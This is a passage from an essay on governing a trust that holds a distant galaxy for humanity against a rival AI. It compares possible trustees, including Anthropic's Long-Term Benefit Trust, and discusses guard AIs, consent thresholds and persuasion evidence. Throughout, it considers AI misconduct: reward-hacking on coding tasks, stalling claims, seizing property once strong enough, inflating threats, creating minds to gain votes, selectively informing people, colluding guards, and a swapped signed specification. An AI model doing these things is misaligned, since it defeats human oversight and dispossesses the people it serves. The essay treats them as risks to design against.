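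Owners could also sell the income from their claims and keep their votes on what happens to South. This would let someone with no interest in galaxies enjoy the money while humans kept the final decision. But the AI would then have a large stake in how those people voted, and they would have little personal reason to refuse if it offered to buy their votes too.

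## Deciding who controls the trust

Votes over South protect people only if someone has to obey them. The aunt in the inheritance example has to obey because the law gives her duties that other people can enforce. A designer can use the same duties to compare possible trustees for South.

### What a trustee owes

Loyalty means the aunt must manage the house for her nephew's benefit, not her own. If she buys the house from the trust, a court will usually cancel the sale at his request, even if she paid a fair price, because she was both buyer and seller and nobody can be sure how hard she bargained for him.

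Impartiality matters when a trust has several beneficiaries. Suppose an aunt is trustee of a house, and one cousin gets the rent for ten years before another cousin gets the house. If she skips repairs during those years to save money, she favours the cousin who gets the rent. A trustee for South would face the same conflict between people alive now and people born in a thousand years.

Prudence requires the care and skill of a sensible person looking after someone else's property, so the aunt can't invest the whole trust in a friend's restaurant. She must also keep accounts and show them to the beneficiaries.

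These duties have force only if someone can enforce them in court. A child can't sue alone, but a court can appoint an adult to act for him. People who will live in the year 3000 can't sue today, and a court order won't remove an AI that has already occupied a galaxy. So a designer should ask who appoints each possible trustee, who can remove it and who can compel it to do its job.

| Holder | Duty under most strain | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who can compel |
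|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Impartiality | Its own voters or rulers | The same people | Its own courts, if the government obeys them |
| International body | Prudence | Member states | Member states, by vote | An international court, if members accept its authority |
| AI company | Loyalty | Shareholders, or a special body they create | Whoever elects the directors | Shareholders and governments |
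| AI system | Accounts, and loyalty if it is also a claimant | Whoever builds and instructs it | Whoever can still switch it off | Other powers of similar strength |
| Several holders who must agree | Prudence | Each party names one | The party that named the holder | The other holders, by refusing consent |

A leading state may be the only human institution with the means to keep rivals out of South. But if it has 5% of the world's people, the other 95% can't vote its government out, and they can rarely sue it without its permission. The state might treat them unfairly without meaning to, by assuming that everyone shares its own citizens' tastes.

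An international body represents more people, but it relies on its members to supply force. In an emergency, such as the asteroid heading for South's living planet, the members may not agree on who should pay before it hits. A body that could act without its members would come close to the world government that critics of the long reflection fear.

### A trust inside an AI company

AI companies might build the systems that reach South first. Their directors usually answer to shareholders, who would rather own South than hold it in trust for others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to make its directors less answerable to shareholders by separating control from ownership. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that mainly lets it elect directors.

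Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* sets out the original terms. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing number of its directors, reaching a majority within four years. The board picked the first trustees, including Paul Christiano, who had proposed letting AI systems compete while humans think. Anthropic says trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026).

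Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the Trust's share elects four of the seven directors, and another special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the founders' majority covers general shareholder matters, and each founder who stays gets one vote on how to use it. Public investors can't outvote the founders or the Trust.

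The Trust's majority of four board seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects only three directors by itself. To appoint or remove the seventh director, it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Nasdaq normally requires this kind of committee to be independent, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* says that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The Trust's power over the board has therefore helped the founders get a say over the seat that gives the Trust its majority.

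If the committee refused every candidate and the seat stayed empty, the Trust would have chosen three of the six remaining directors, which isn't a majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) noted that one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since May, and that the chief executive could break ties under the charter then in force.

According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly either and would have to choose directors willing to do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) states that the Trust can stop company decisions. The charter that loops read gave the Trust a right to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but the Trust would presumably have had to block them through its directors.

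Outsiders would also struggle to make the trustees do their job. The Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, so humanity has no obvious right to sue. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, but these are the parties whose interests the Trust is supposed to weigh against everyone else's. Under the original terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, although the required majority rose as the Trust gained power. loops found no such override in the charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which nobody had published by early October 2026.

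A trust for South could copy some of this. The Trust's share pays no income and the trustees can't sell it, so they have no financial reason to want a higher share price. The Standard reports that once most of the founders have left, the board will split into three groups with overlapping three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace the whole board at once. But a trust for South should publish its terms and let ordinary claim holders enforce them. Anthropic called the structure an experiment and said it wasn't ready to offer it as an example for others. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor cited by Head Topics, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes expensive.

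### When the trustee is an AI

The AI that wants to build in both regions would have a conflict of interest as trustee for either. A ban on buying South wouldn't be enough, because the AI could obey it and still recommend another century of study whenever humans came close to claiming the region. A separate AI with no plans for South would be a better choice, but someone has to confirm that it has no such plans and won't make a deal with the first AI.

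An AI trustee would have to respect the limits of its authority for centuries, often at distances where nobody could test it. Developers can't yet guarantee much simpler kinds of obedience. Current systems cheat on programming tasks, as a commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* points out, even though people can check that work.

An AI trustee may also understand South much better than its beneficiaries do, which makes it a good manager but its reports hard to check. Humans could pay a second AI to look for mistakes. This should work when a mistake is easier to recognise than to find. For example, if the trustee reports that a planet is lifeless, the auditor only needs to produce one living cell to disprove it. But if the trustee reports that humans would get bored with wild planets within a century, no single observation could refute it, and humans would have to choose between two experts whose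 reasoning they can't follow.

An AI trustee could also remain in office for a million years, whereas an aunt eventually retires or dies, and her replacement can look through the books. Humans might keep the legal right to dismiss the AI but lose the ability to run South without it. One precaution is to make the trustee hand over to a separately built successor every few decades, while everything is going well, so that people find out early if the handover doesn't work.

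### A guard on every probe

Forethought's nightwatchman would do a narrower job. It is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property. Such a state needs police nearby, but news that someone had conquered a distant galaxy might take millions of years to reach its neighbours. The proposal would therefore put a superintelligent guard in every inhabited star system and make it strong enough to defeat anyone there. This develops a passing suggestion in AI 2040's space supplement.

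The guard would watch large factories and any new AI systems, and it would stop probes from leaving unless they carried a copy of it. Its short list of rules would protect property and forbid anyone to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. It could also stop people from burning up stars in a race to claim territory. Destroying the universe may be possible, because physicists can't rule out "vacuum decay", in which a bubble of destruction expands at the speed of light. Forethought hopes that triggering it is physically impossible.

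For a trust over South, the guard would act more like an escrow agent than like the aunt. It would keep the AI out without having to decide what South is for. It could also enforce leases and buy-back rights. But someone else would have to invest the human share and decide when to release it.

Forethought lists serious drawbacks to sending out the guards. Doing so would lock in a set of rules almost permanently. Rules that were too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress, but somebody would find a way around rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. A bug in a guard that everybody used could endanger every settled star system at once. The surveillance might also make the future worse for people who care about privacy or self-government.

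The authors wouldn't trust any present government to control these resources. They think it will probably become possible to build AI systems that provably stay within a precise set of tasks. If it doesn't, they would probably oppose their own proposal.

Even a proof that the guard follows its rules exactly would not show that the rules mean what people intended. Nobody has an exact definition of astronomical suffering, for instance. And anyone who passed as one of the "legitimate authorities" that may update the rules could redirect every guard at once.

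The risk from bugs depends partly on how many guard designs are used. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and flaws in different designs are independent. If every probe carries the same design, there is a 1% chance that all the guards fail. If ten designs each guard a tenth of the systems, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one design fails, though the others will probably still work. Forethought worries about this trade-off because a single unguarded system might be able to destroy everything within its reach.

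Putting three different guards on every probe, and letting any two overrule the third, would cut the chance of failure sharply, to about 0.03%, if the guards' flaws are independent. But three guards from the same laboratory might easily share a mistake, and three clever guards might agree to break the rules.

### Requiring several holders to agree

The same reasoning applies to control of the trust as a whole. Suppose the five holders are a state, an international body, a company, an AI system and an assembly of ordinary people chosen by lot. Suppose also that each holder, independently of the others, has a 10% chance of approving a theft of South and a 10% chance of obstructing a proper release. These numbers are only illustrative.

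| Consents needed | Chance that a theft succeeds | Chance that a proper release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Unanimity protects South strongly against theft, but it also lets any one holder keep humans waiting forever. A simple majority balances these risks much better. The threshold can vary by decision. One holder could order an emergency repair, while a release could require approval from three and an irreversible use approval from four.

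The holders could also do different jobs. A guard could keep intruders out of South but have no power to invest or spend. A manager could invest the human share but have no power to give any of it away. An assembly of humans could decide when to release South without having physical control of it. A dishonest manager would need the guard's help to steal anything. This looks better than relying on any single holder in the table of candidates, but the five holders are unlikely to be as independent as we assumed in the arithmetic. An AI that can persuade one of them can probably persuade three, and if all of them rely on its advice, they may all make the same mistake.

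### Why a stronger party would honour the trust

If one AI can defeat everyone else, it can ignore both the trust's holders and its beneficiaries. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights always depend on power. The Aztecs' ownership of their gold didn't stop the Spanish from taking it. According to the essay, a superintelligence that could use the universe as it liked probably wouldn't hand the universe to humans, who might later replace that superintelligence with another AI.

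One reply is that developers might build an AI inclined to honour the trust. A commenter on the essay expects that AI systems, if they turn out well, will follow their developers' written specifications as intended. These documents would probably tell the AI to obey the law and defer to some board. The companies and officials who would have to approve any change mostly benefit from the existing order, and they might have little time to replace it anyway. Human property could therefore survive the arrival of superintelligence by default.

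Others in the discussion were unconvinced. The cheating on programming tasks suggests that current systems haven't fully absorbed their instructions, and developers wrote those instructions for chatbots. Another commenter described how a company's leader could get around the safeguards by having the AI obey whichever public specification carries the company's digital signature, keeping a copy of the signing key, and replacing the document at the last moment. Each step might look harmless by itself. Whoever can change a trustee's instructions effectively appoints the trustee, so a change should require several holders' consent and long notice.

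*On Owning Galaxies* also argues that even a benevolent AI would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. This is a good argument against a billionaire who expects to exchange shares for galaxies, but a much weaker one against a trust for all humans, because an AI that cared about humanity would have its own reasons to keep something for people.

Other powers could also enforce the trust. If there are many AI systems of similar strength, they may respect one another's property because war would leave them worse off. The essay accepts this but argues that they would leave humans out, much as dogs and humans mostly ignore each other's ways of claiming property. Humans might do better if a loyal AI represented them, since the other systems would then be dealing with an equal. Humans could also ask the AI systems to record all holdings under the same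 rules, including those of humans, so that a party that seized South would cast doubt on everybody's titles. Both ideas fail if one AI becomes stronger than all the rest combined.

Finally, the AI might gain more from peace. Suppose it owns North, worth 50 points to it, and could try to seize South for another 50. If it fails, the other powers take everything it has, so trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. If peaceful dealings with humans bring the AI another 20 points, which it would lose by attempting a seizure, the chance must be above 70%.

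A smaller human share is safer still. If the AI already has 90 points and the trust holds only 10, the AI needs more than a 90% chance of success to risk seizing the rest, even without gains from trade. Humans therefore have a reason to accept less than half, but anyone facing a credible threat has a similar reason to concede. An AI that understood this could exaggerate its willingness to fight in order to get a larger share.

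This kind of deterrence also weakens with time. An AI that has a 30% chance of taking South in the first year might have a 99% chance a century later, which would endanger the trust even if the agreement hadn't changed. Trade and rival powers can protect humans only while the AI might lose. After that, the trust depends on the AI's motives. An agreement can't make those motives reliable, so a trust meant to outlast human strength needs an AI that already has reliable motives when the holding period begins.

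### Artificial minds as beneficiaries

So far, humans have been the trust's beneficiaries and the AI has been a rival. Artificial minds might deserve to be beneficiaries too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that some digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than any human. There might be enormous numbers of them living on very little, or each might benefit far more than a person would from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

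A trustee who gave resources to whoever would benefit most might have to hand South to digital minds straight away. A compromise could give both sides most of what they want, because the reachable universe is so large. If humans kept only one part in 10,000 of its 20 billion galaxies, they would have 2 million galaxies, or about 20 million stars for each of ten billion people. Digital minds would still have nearly everything. This might satisfy somebody who mainly wants humans to live well, though anyone who thinks humans have a right to half won't accept it.

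Digital minds that already exist have a better case for inclusion than those an AI only plans to create. If a billion contented minds already live in North, shutting down their computers would harm them. But if plans to create minds also counted as claims, the AI could increase its share just by planning to create more. It could also design the new minds to want whatever it wanted. They could then learn every relevant fact about South, sincerely ask for computers there, and outvote the humans.

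A rule could admit artificial minds that existed when the trust began and require later ones to draw on their creator's share. This would stop the AI from creating minds to gain more claims, but a mind whose creator had nothing left to give would receive nothing. The designer would also have to justify treating artificial minds differently from human children. Perhaps humans who want very large families should also have to provide for them from their own shares.

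Nobody knows how to tell which artificial systems have experiences that matter. Humans would give up part of South for no benefit if the trust included systems that feel nothing, but excluding systems that can suffer or flourish would dispossess them. One response is to hold a separate share for artificial minds, with its own trustee, until people understand more about them. A single trustee would find it hard to be impartial, since a human might favour humans and an AI might favour minds like itself.

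### Mandates that expire

Nobody is likely to get all of this right the first time, which is a reason to appoint trustees for limited terms. Jefferson proposed his 19-year limit on laws because he thought one generation had no right to bind the next. Under a similar rule, South would stay in trust for the beneficiaries, but the trustee would need a new appointment to keep managing it when the term ended.

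Intelsat's interim agreements, by contrast, stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. This avoids a gap, but it gives any party that does well under the interim terms a reason to negotiate slowly. Jefferson's rule has the opposite weakness, since it rewards whoever would prefer a lapse.

A gap is especially dangerous when the trustee occupies the property. If an AI's mandate ends and nobody has agreed on a successor, the AI has no legal right to South, but its machines are still there. Over a thousand years, a mandate with 20-year terms would need about 50 renewals. If each had a 1% chance of failing, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one lapse. So the trust needs to name the next trustee before the current one starts work, and to give the successor its own copy of the surveys and its own means of running South. During a gap, the old trustee could make repairs but not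 build anything new. An AI trustee could also leave some of its own property near Earth as security, where others could take it if the AI refused to leave.

A twenty-year term may be too long. Suppose capital doubled every year. A trustee that invested for itself would end its term about a million times richer than it began, and people who could easily have removed it in the first year might be unable to by the last. The mandate could end earlier if the trustee's own wealth or computing power passed an agreed limit, though someone would have to be able to measure them. Short terms don't help much if the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's trustees serve for a year at a time, but a group that had gone wrong together could keep re-electing people who agreed with it.

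Forethought suggests that even the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star system and the expansion of space has carried the galaxies out of contact. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to another, and most of the lives in the universe might still be to come, free of surveillance. But nobody would be left to stop a cruel civilisation from creating suffering within its own galaxy, or to protect an unclaimed South. If humans hadn't decided what they wanted by then, whoever lived in the South would keep it.

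## Deciding when humans know enough to claim

The trust must define readiness, or nobody can tell whether humans have decided in time. The grandson is considered ready for his inheritance when he turns twenty-one, but no birthday can mark readiness for a galaxy. The designer therefore has to specify what people must know or have experienced before their choice between North and South counts.

### What "informed" could mean

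Philosophers face a similar question when they ask what is good for a person whose wants may rest on mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. Marrying him would satisfy her desire but make her worse off. Somebody who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, even though he would love it. Many philosophers, inspired partly by John Stuart Mill, have concluded that a person's good depends on what she would want if she understood her options. They usually call such wants informed desires, but most are idealized preferences, because the person may never gain that understanding.

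The theories differ in how much a person has to understand. Richard Brandt asked which of her desires would survive if she vividly and repeatedly confronted them with the information available in her own day. By that standard, people could be informed about South once they had absorbed what present telescopes show. According to gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that surveys this debate, Don Loeb objected that a person's good would then depend implausibly on the state of science in her lifetime.

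Peter Railton's standard is stricter. In the definition Rosati (1995) quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self advises the actual self rather than choosing for itself. An expert skier might want the steepest slope for herself and still tell her beginner self to take the gentle one. Similarly, a very wise human might love the experience the AI plans for South and still advise people today to avoid it.

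James Griffin gave desire a less fundamental role. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) reports his claim that it is only reasonable to desire what is desirable, valuable or good. A trustee who followed Griffin would want people to know the facts about a region and also to see what makes it worth having. But the trustee would then need its own view of what is worth having to judge whether anyone was ready to claim the region.

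The philosopher David Enoch argues that people who think desires make things good have no reason to correct those desires. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture isn't a desire for the thing as it is. A careful ice-cream taster rinses her mouth between flavours to find out what each one is like, and she can do this without knowing which she ought to prefer. This seems right, and it helps the designer of a trust, because testers don't need to know whether North or South is better to check whether someone understands what each would be like.

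*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied similar ideas to what a superintelligence should aim for. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says there is a sense in which Fred wants box B. Under this proposal, the AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed.

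He names three ways such a prediction can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred might end up wanting any of several things. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain if he got a banana and also complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to Fred as he is now. Fred would readily accept a short-distance prediction, would need years of education to accept a medium-distance one, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

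Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant descendants would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that might justify protecting cheesecakes, but not making everyone eat them. When humanity's wishes depend on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. For South, this would let a trustee stop a use that humans would probably regret, but not start one based on an equally uncertain prediction.

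### Whether anyone could know enough to compare whole lives

Sobel called the full-information approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He argued that some lives can't be understood from outside, so an adviser who has to compare them must live them. One of the two ways to do this is to live them one after another and remember them all. But the adviser's memories would distort his experience of some later lives. For example, a person who remembers many first kisses can no longer find out what a first kiss is like for someone who has never had one.

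In the second version, the adviser forgets each life before he starts the next, and gets all his memories back at the end. He then has many sets of reactions, which may conflict. For example, the self who lived quietly and the self who lived ambitiously may each find the other's life empty or dull. Sobel also argues, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that people value things as they do largely because of the limitations that full information removes. An adviser without those limitations may no longer value things as a human does.

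Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, sets out two objections made by Rosati. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. An adviser who fully understood her life would have to feel the friends' discomfort, and so would need empathy. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what this adviser wants for her. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with something she cares about, and that full information can break that connection.

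Her other objection is that the adviser may be impossible. A person can choose peach ice cream over licorice without changing their tastes, but appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different sort of person than appreciating a life of stubborn insensitivity. To fully appreciate both, the adviser would have to change personality so completely that nobody would remain who could prefer one life to the other.

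Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply to people who know everything about their options, and that a theory could instead require only that people know everything they are capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* similarly replies that Sobel's argument assumes the adviser must never err, and that an adviser who may sometimes be wrong can work with incomplete information, as people do when they choose a career. One commenter on the post adds that some lives might have no definite ranking.

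These replies support a modest standard, but the demand for full information remains doubtful. Loeb (1995) wanted to abandon the whole approach, but in 2009 Sobel still considered some form of informed desire the most plausible account of well-being. If a trust required humans to know everything about North and South before claiming, it might never let anyone claim. Rosati's own "ordinary optimal conditions" are a more usable standard. They require a person to be free of emotional distress and aware of the available information, which is demanding but possible.

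### When learning changes the person who judges

Paul (2019) opens a summary of her 2014 book on transformative experience with a story in which Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. You have talked to his minions, who all say the choice is easy. Only vampires know what being a vampire is like, but becoming vampires may have changed their preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes epistemic from personal transformation. An experience transforms someone epistemically if it teaches her what something is like and nothing else could, and personally if it changes central features such as her core preferences and aims. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first with durian, a fruit that people either love or despise. You can't learn how you will feel about it from hearing that it smells like dead rats.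 You have to taste it, which probably won't change your other values.

The AI's plan for South could have both effects. Suppose a woman values a wild South at 70 and the new experience at 30. After trying the experience for a month, she values it at 80 and the wild South at 20. She now knows more, so a simple information test would count her new preference and ignore the old one. But before the trial, she might have said that such a change would mean something had gone wrong with her. Sebo and Paul (2019) raise both difficulties in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*. Nobody can predict the value of such an outcome well when deciding, and it is unclear whether only the earlier preferences should count.

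According to Bykvist's (2015) review of *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that such a choice can be rational if you value discovering what the experience is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. Bykvist finds this surprising, and it does seem too strong. Someone who objects to drinking other people's blood can sensibly refuse to become a vampire without knowing how it feels. Likewise, someone who thinks a living planet has a right to be left alone may be ready to decide about it without trying anything.

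A trial with volunteers might help everybody else, if the trustee recorded the volunteers' preferences before the trial, just after it, and again after a long time without the experience. Approval that faded would suggest that the experience had worked more like a drug. People who hadn't volunteered could then decide whether they wanted to become like those who had. This would stop the AI from presenting a changed population as a better-informed one, though it wouldn't settle whose preferences should count.

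### How much knowledge is enough

Since complete knowledge may be impossible, a designer needs some way to decide when further learning isn't worth the delay. Take the two regions that humans will value at 90 and 10, and let *p* be the chance that humans choose the better one. Their average is then:

90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 80*p*

If *p* is 75%, humans average 70 points. Another century of study that raised *p* to 80% would bring them to 74, so the study would be worthwhile if waiting destroyed less than about 5% of the value. At 95% they average 86, and a century that raised *p* to 96% would be worthwhile only if waiting destroyed less than about 0.9%. If each year of waiting adds a one in 10,000 chance that someone seizes or destroys everything, a century loses about 1% of the value on average, so humans should keep studying at 75% and claim at 95%. These figures are illustrative, but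 they show how humans could be ready to choose while a real chance of error remained.

Nobody can measure *p* without already knowing which region is better. A trustee could instead check how often people change their minds after further study. If hardly anyone does, more study of the same kind probably won't improve the choice much. But stable opinions can still be wrong, particularly if everyone has learned from the same teacher.

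### Five possible release tests

A trust needs a test that people can actually apply. The table compares five.

| Release test | Error it tends to make | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Too early if people learn slowly, too late if they learn fast | Ignorant claimants in the first case; people who die waiting in the second |
| Competence examination | Refuses people who disagree with the examiners, and passes people who have memorised answers | Mostly the people it refuses |
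| Vote after deliberation | Imposes one group's haste or caution on everyone | The outvoted minority and people not yet born |
| Trustee's prediction | Mistakes the trustee's views for what humans would want | All beneficiaries, who may never find out |
| Claim on demand | Releases property to people who are ignorant, desperate or misled | The claimant, and everyone else if the use is permanent |

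A fixed release date is hard to manipulate and easy to check. But suppose humans are equally likely to need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years to learn enough to claim South. A trust that released South after 1,000 years would be equally likely to release it on time, 9,000 years too early or 900 years too late.

An examination could adjust to what people have learned, but when few people are ready, even an accurate one can pass more unready people than ready ones. If 5% are ready and the examination correctly judges 90% of both the ready and the unready, then 14% pass and about two thirds of those aren't ready. The examiners also have power over the people they test, as the American government's competency commissions had over Native American landholders. Examiners who want to keep the property can always write harder questions. So the examination should cover only facts about North and South, and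 somebody other than the trustee should mark it.

Voting spreads this power more widely. A large electorate tends to correct scattered mistakes, but it magnifies mistakes that voters share. If 1,001 voters each have an independent 55% chance of picking the better region, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. But if a shared adviser misleads them so that each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time.

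A trustee that predicts what humans would want avoids elections and examinations. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that thoughtful AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He suggests that if there are no moral facts, an AI could work out which moral theories people would reach after ideal reflection and give each theory seats in an imaginary parliament. If half of humanity would come to care only about total welfare, for example, that theory would get half the seats. Before handing over such decisions, he would require good evidence of the AI's motives, a record of sound lower-stakes decisions, and signs of real philosophical ability.

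Yudkowsky expects that humans who heard the right moral answers might reject them or not care. This may be true, but it is close to Rosati's objection to the ideal adviser. If the AI claims South on people's behalf for reasons they would neither recognise nor care about, it is hard to see how the claim is theirs. Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life people shouldn't predict a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, since an AI that grants a fatal wish because Fred insisted hasn't helped Fred. But a trustee with its own plans for South looks much more like the politician.

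A trustee could still use predictions to delay the release of property. It might predict that people would regret a claim, publish its reasons, and hold up the release for ten years. If the claimants still disagreed with the prediction after that, they would get the property. This would limit the harm from a bad prediction to ten years, and the trustee couldn't claim anything in the claimants' name.

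### When the beneficiaries agree to end the trust

English law already has a version of claim on demand. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a man left shares on trust for Daniel Vautier, with the dividends to build up until Vautier turned 25. Vautier asked for the shares at 21, and the court let him have them because nobody else had an interest in them. Under the rule named after this case, adult beneficiaries of sound mind who are together entitled to all the property can end the trust, even if its founder wanted it to continue.

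For the court, it was enough that Vautier was an adult and the shares were his. It didn't ask whether he understood shares or would spend them wisely. American courts are generally more protective of the founder's wishes, and may keep a trust going if ending it would defeat one of its important purposes. A grandmother in England can also give someone else a stake, for instance by leaving the money to a cousin if her grandson dies before 30. The grandson then can't end the trust without the cousin's agreement.

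The rule is a strong safeguard for humans in principle, because a trustee couldn't hold South against all of them together. But it would almost never apply in practice, because everyone would have to agree. If each of ten billion people had only a one in a million chance of refusing, about 10,000 would refuse. There will always be babies too young to agree, and future generations can't be asked. Under a 1958 statute, English courts can sometimes approve a change for unborn beneficiaries if it would benefit them, but a court asked to do this for South would have to judge what unborn people will want from a galaxy.

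One alternative is to close the list of beneficiaries on a set date, which would disinherit everyone born later. It might be better to let the living end the trust only for their own share. If there were ten billion living beneficiaries and ninety billion expected future ones, the living could take at most a tenth. English courts often let one adult beneficiary withdraw a separate share of property that divides easily, such as money, provided the withdrawal doesn't harm the others. Under a similar rule, the living might be able to withdraw a share of a galaxy's common stars, but not of its only living planet.

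### How far information moves preferences

All of these tests assume that learning meaningfully changes what people want. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend at America in One Room, a deliberative poll. Organisers of such polls survey a representative sample, give its members balanced briefings, let them question experts and talk in small groups, then survey them again. After the weekend, several strongly partisan proposals had lost much of their support within the party that had favoured them. This is good evidence that brief, balanced discussion can move opinions, but weaker evidence that the new opinions were better, because no independent answer exists to compare them with.

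Opinions about unfamiliar goods can also change for bad reasons. In an experiment Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described in 2003, business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers. They said whether they would pay that many dollars for various goods, including wine and a cordless keyboard, and then bid for them. Students with the highest numbers bid roughly two to three times as much as those with the lowest, although the digits had nothing to do with the goods. Nearly all the students still offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

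People may know which of two things they prefer well before they can put a sensible price on either. A designer could therefore let humans choose between North and South before letting them sell or swap parts of a region. Choosing requires only a ranking, whereas an AI could easily distort a sale or swap by suggesting the opening price.

### When the AI supplies the information

The best evidence on how AI can shift opinions comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with either an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an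 AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

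Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage mainly to how much information they gave. The systems wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. An AI limited to roughly human speed and length did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. People were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

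This undermines any release test that treats people as informed because they have heard a lot. An AI that wanted South could give people facts until they felt well prepared, so the trustee could infer very little from that feeling. The AI wouldn't have to lie. If a hundred true facts are relevant and forty favour its plan, it could teach those forty thoroughly, and the people it taught might pass a factual test.

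Suppose 60% of voters oppose giving South to the AI. If the AI converted 48% of them and lost no supporters, support would rise from 40% to about 69%. This is only an illustration, since opinions about British policies may be easier or harder to change than opinions about galaxies. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, and everyone knows very little about South.

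Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. So a trust could require people to confirm a claim a year after their last conversation with anyone who stands to gain from it. This would protect them well against a single attempt at persuasion. But the AI could have centuries to persuade them, and the study doesn't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

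Other safeguards follow from the same results. A trust could limit the length and speed of an interested AI's messages, although the slowed AI still moved opinions about as much as skilled debaters did. It could have independent reviewers check the AI's claims before anyone relied on them, since listeners can't be expected to catch the false ones. It could also let a second AI argue the other side. This might work, but people in the study spoke to one persuader at a time, so the study doesn't show whether opposing AIs would offset each other's influence or just overwhelm people with claims.

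These results also have limits. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and the debaters couldn't paste in prepared answers. People might resist an AI's arguments more if they would lose a galaxy by believing them. Still, a designer would be unwise to let the AI that wants South teach the only course on it.

### People who are ready early, and people who never are

Humans won't all be ready to claim at the same time. One person may know within a year that she wants a quiet star with room for her family, while her neighbour stays undecided all his life and his sister refuses to think about the question. A single release date would either make her wait for the other two or force them to choose when she is ready.

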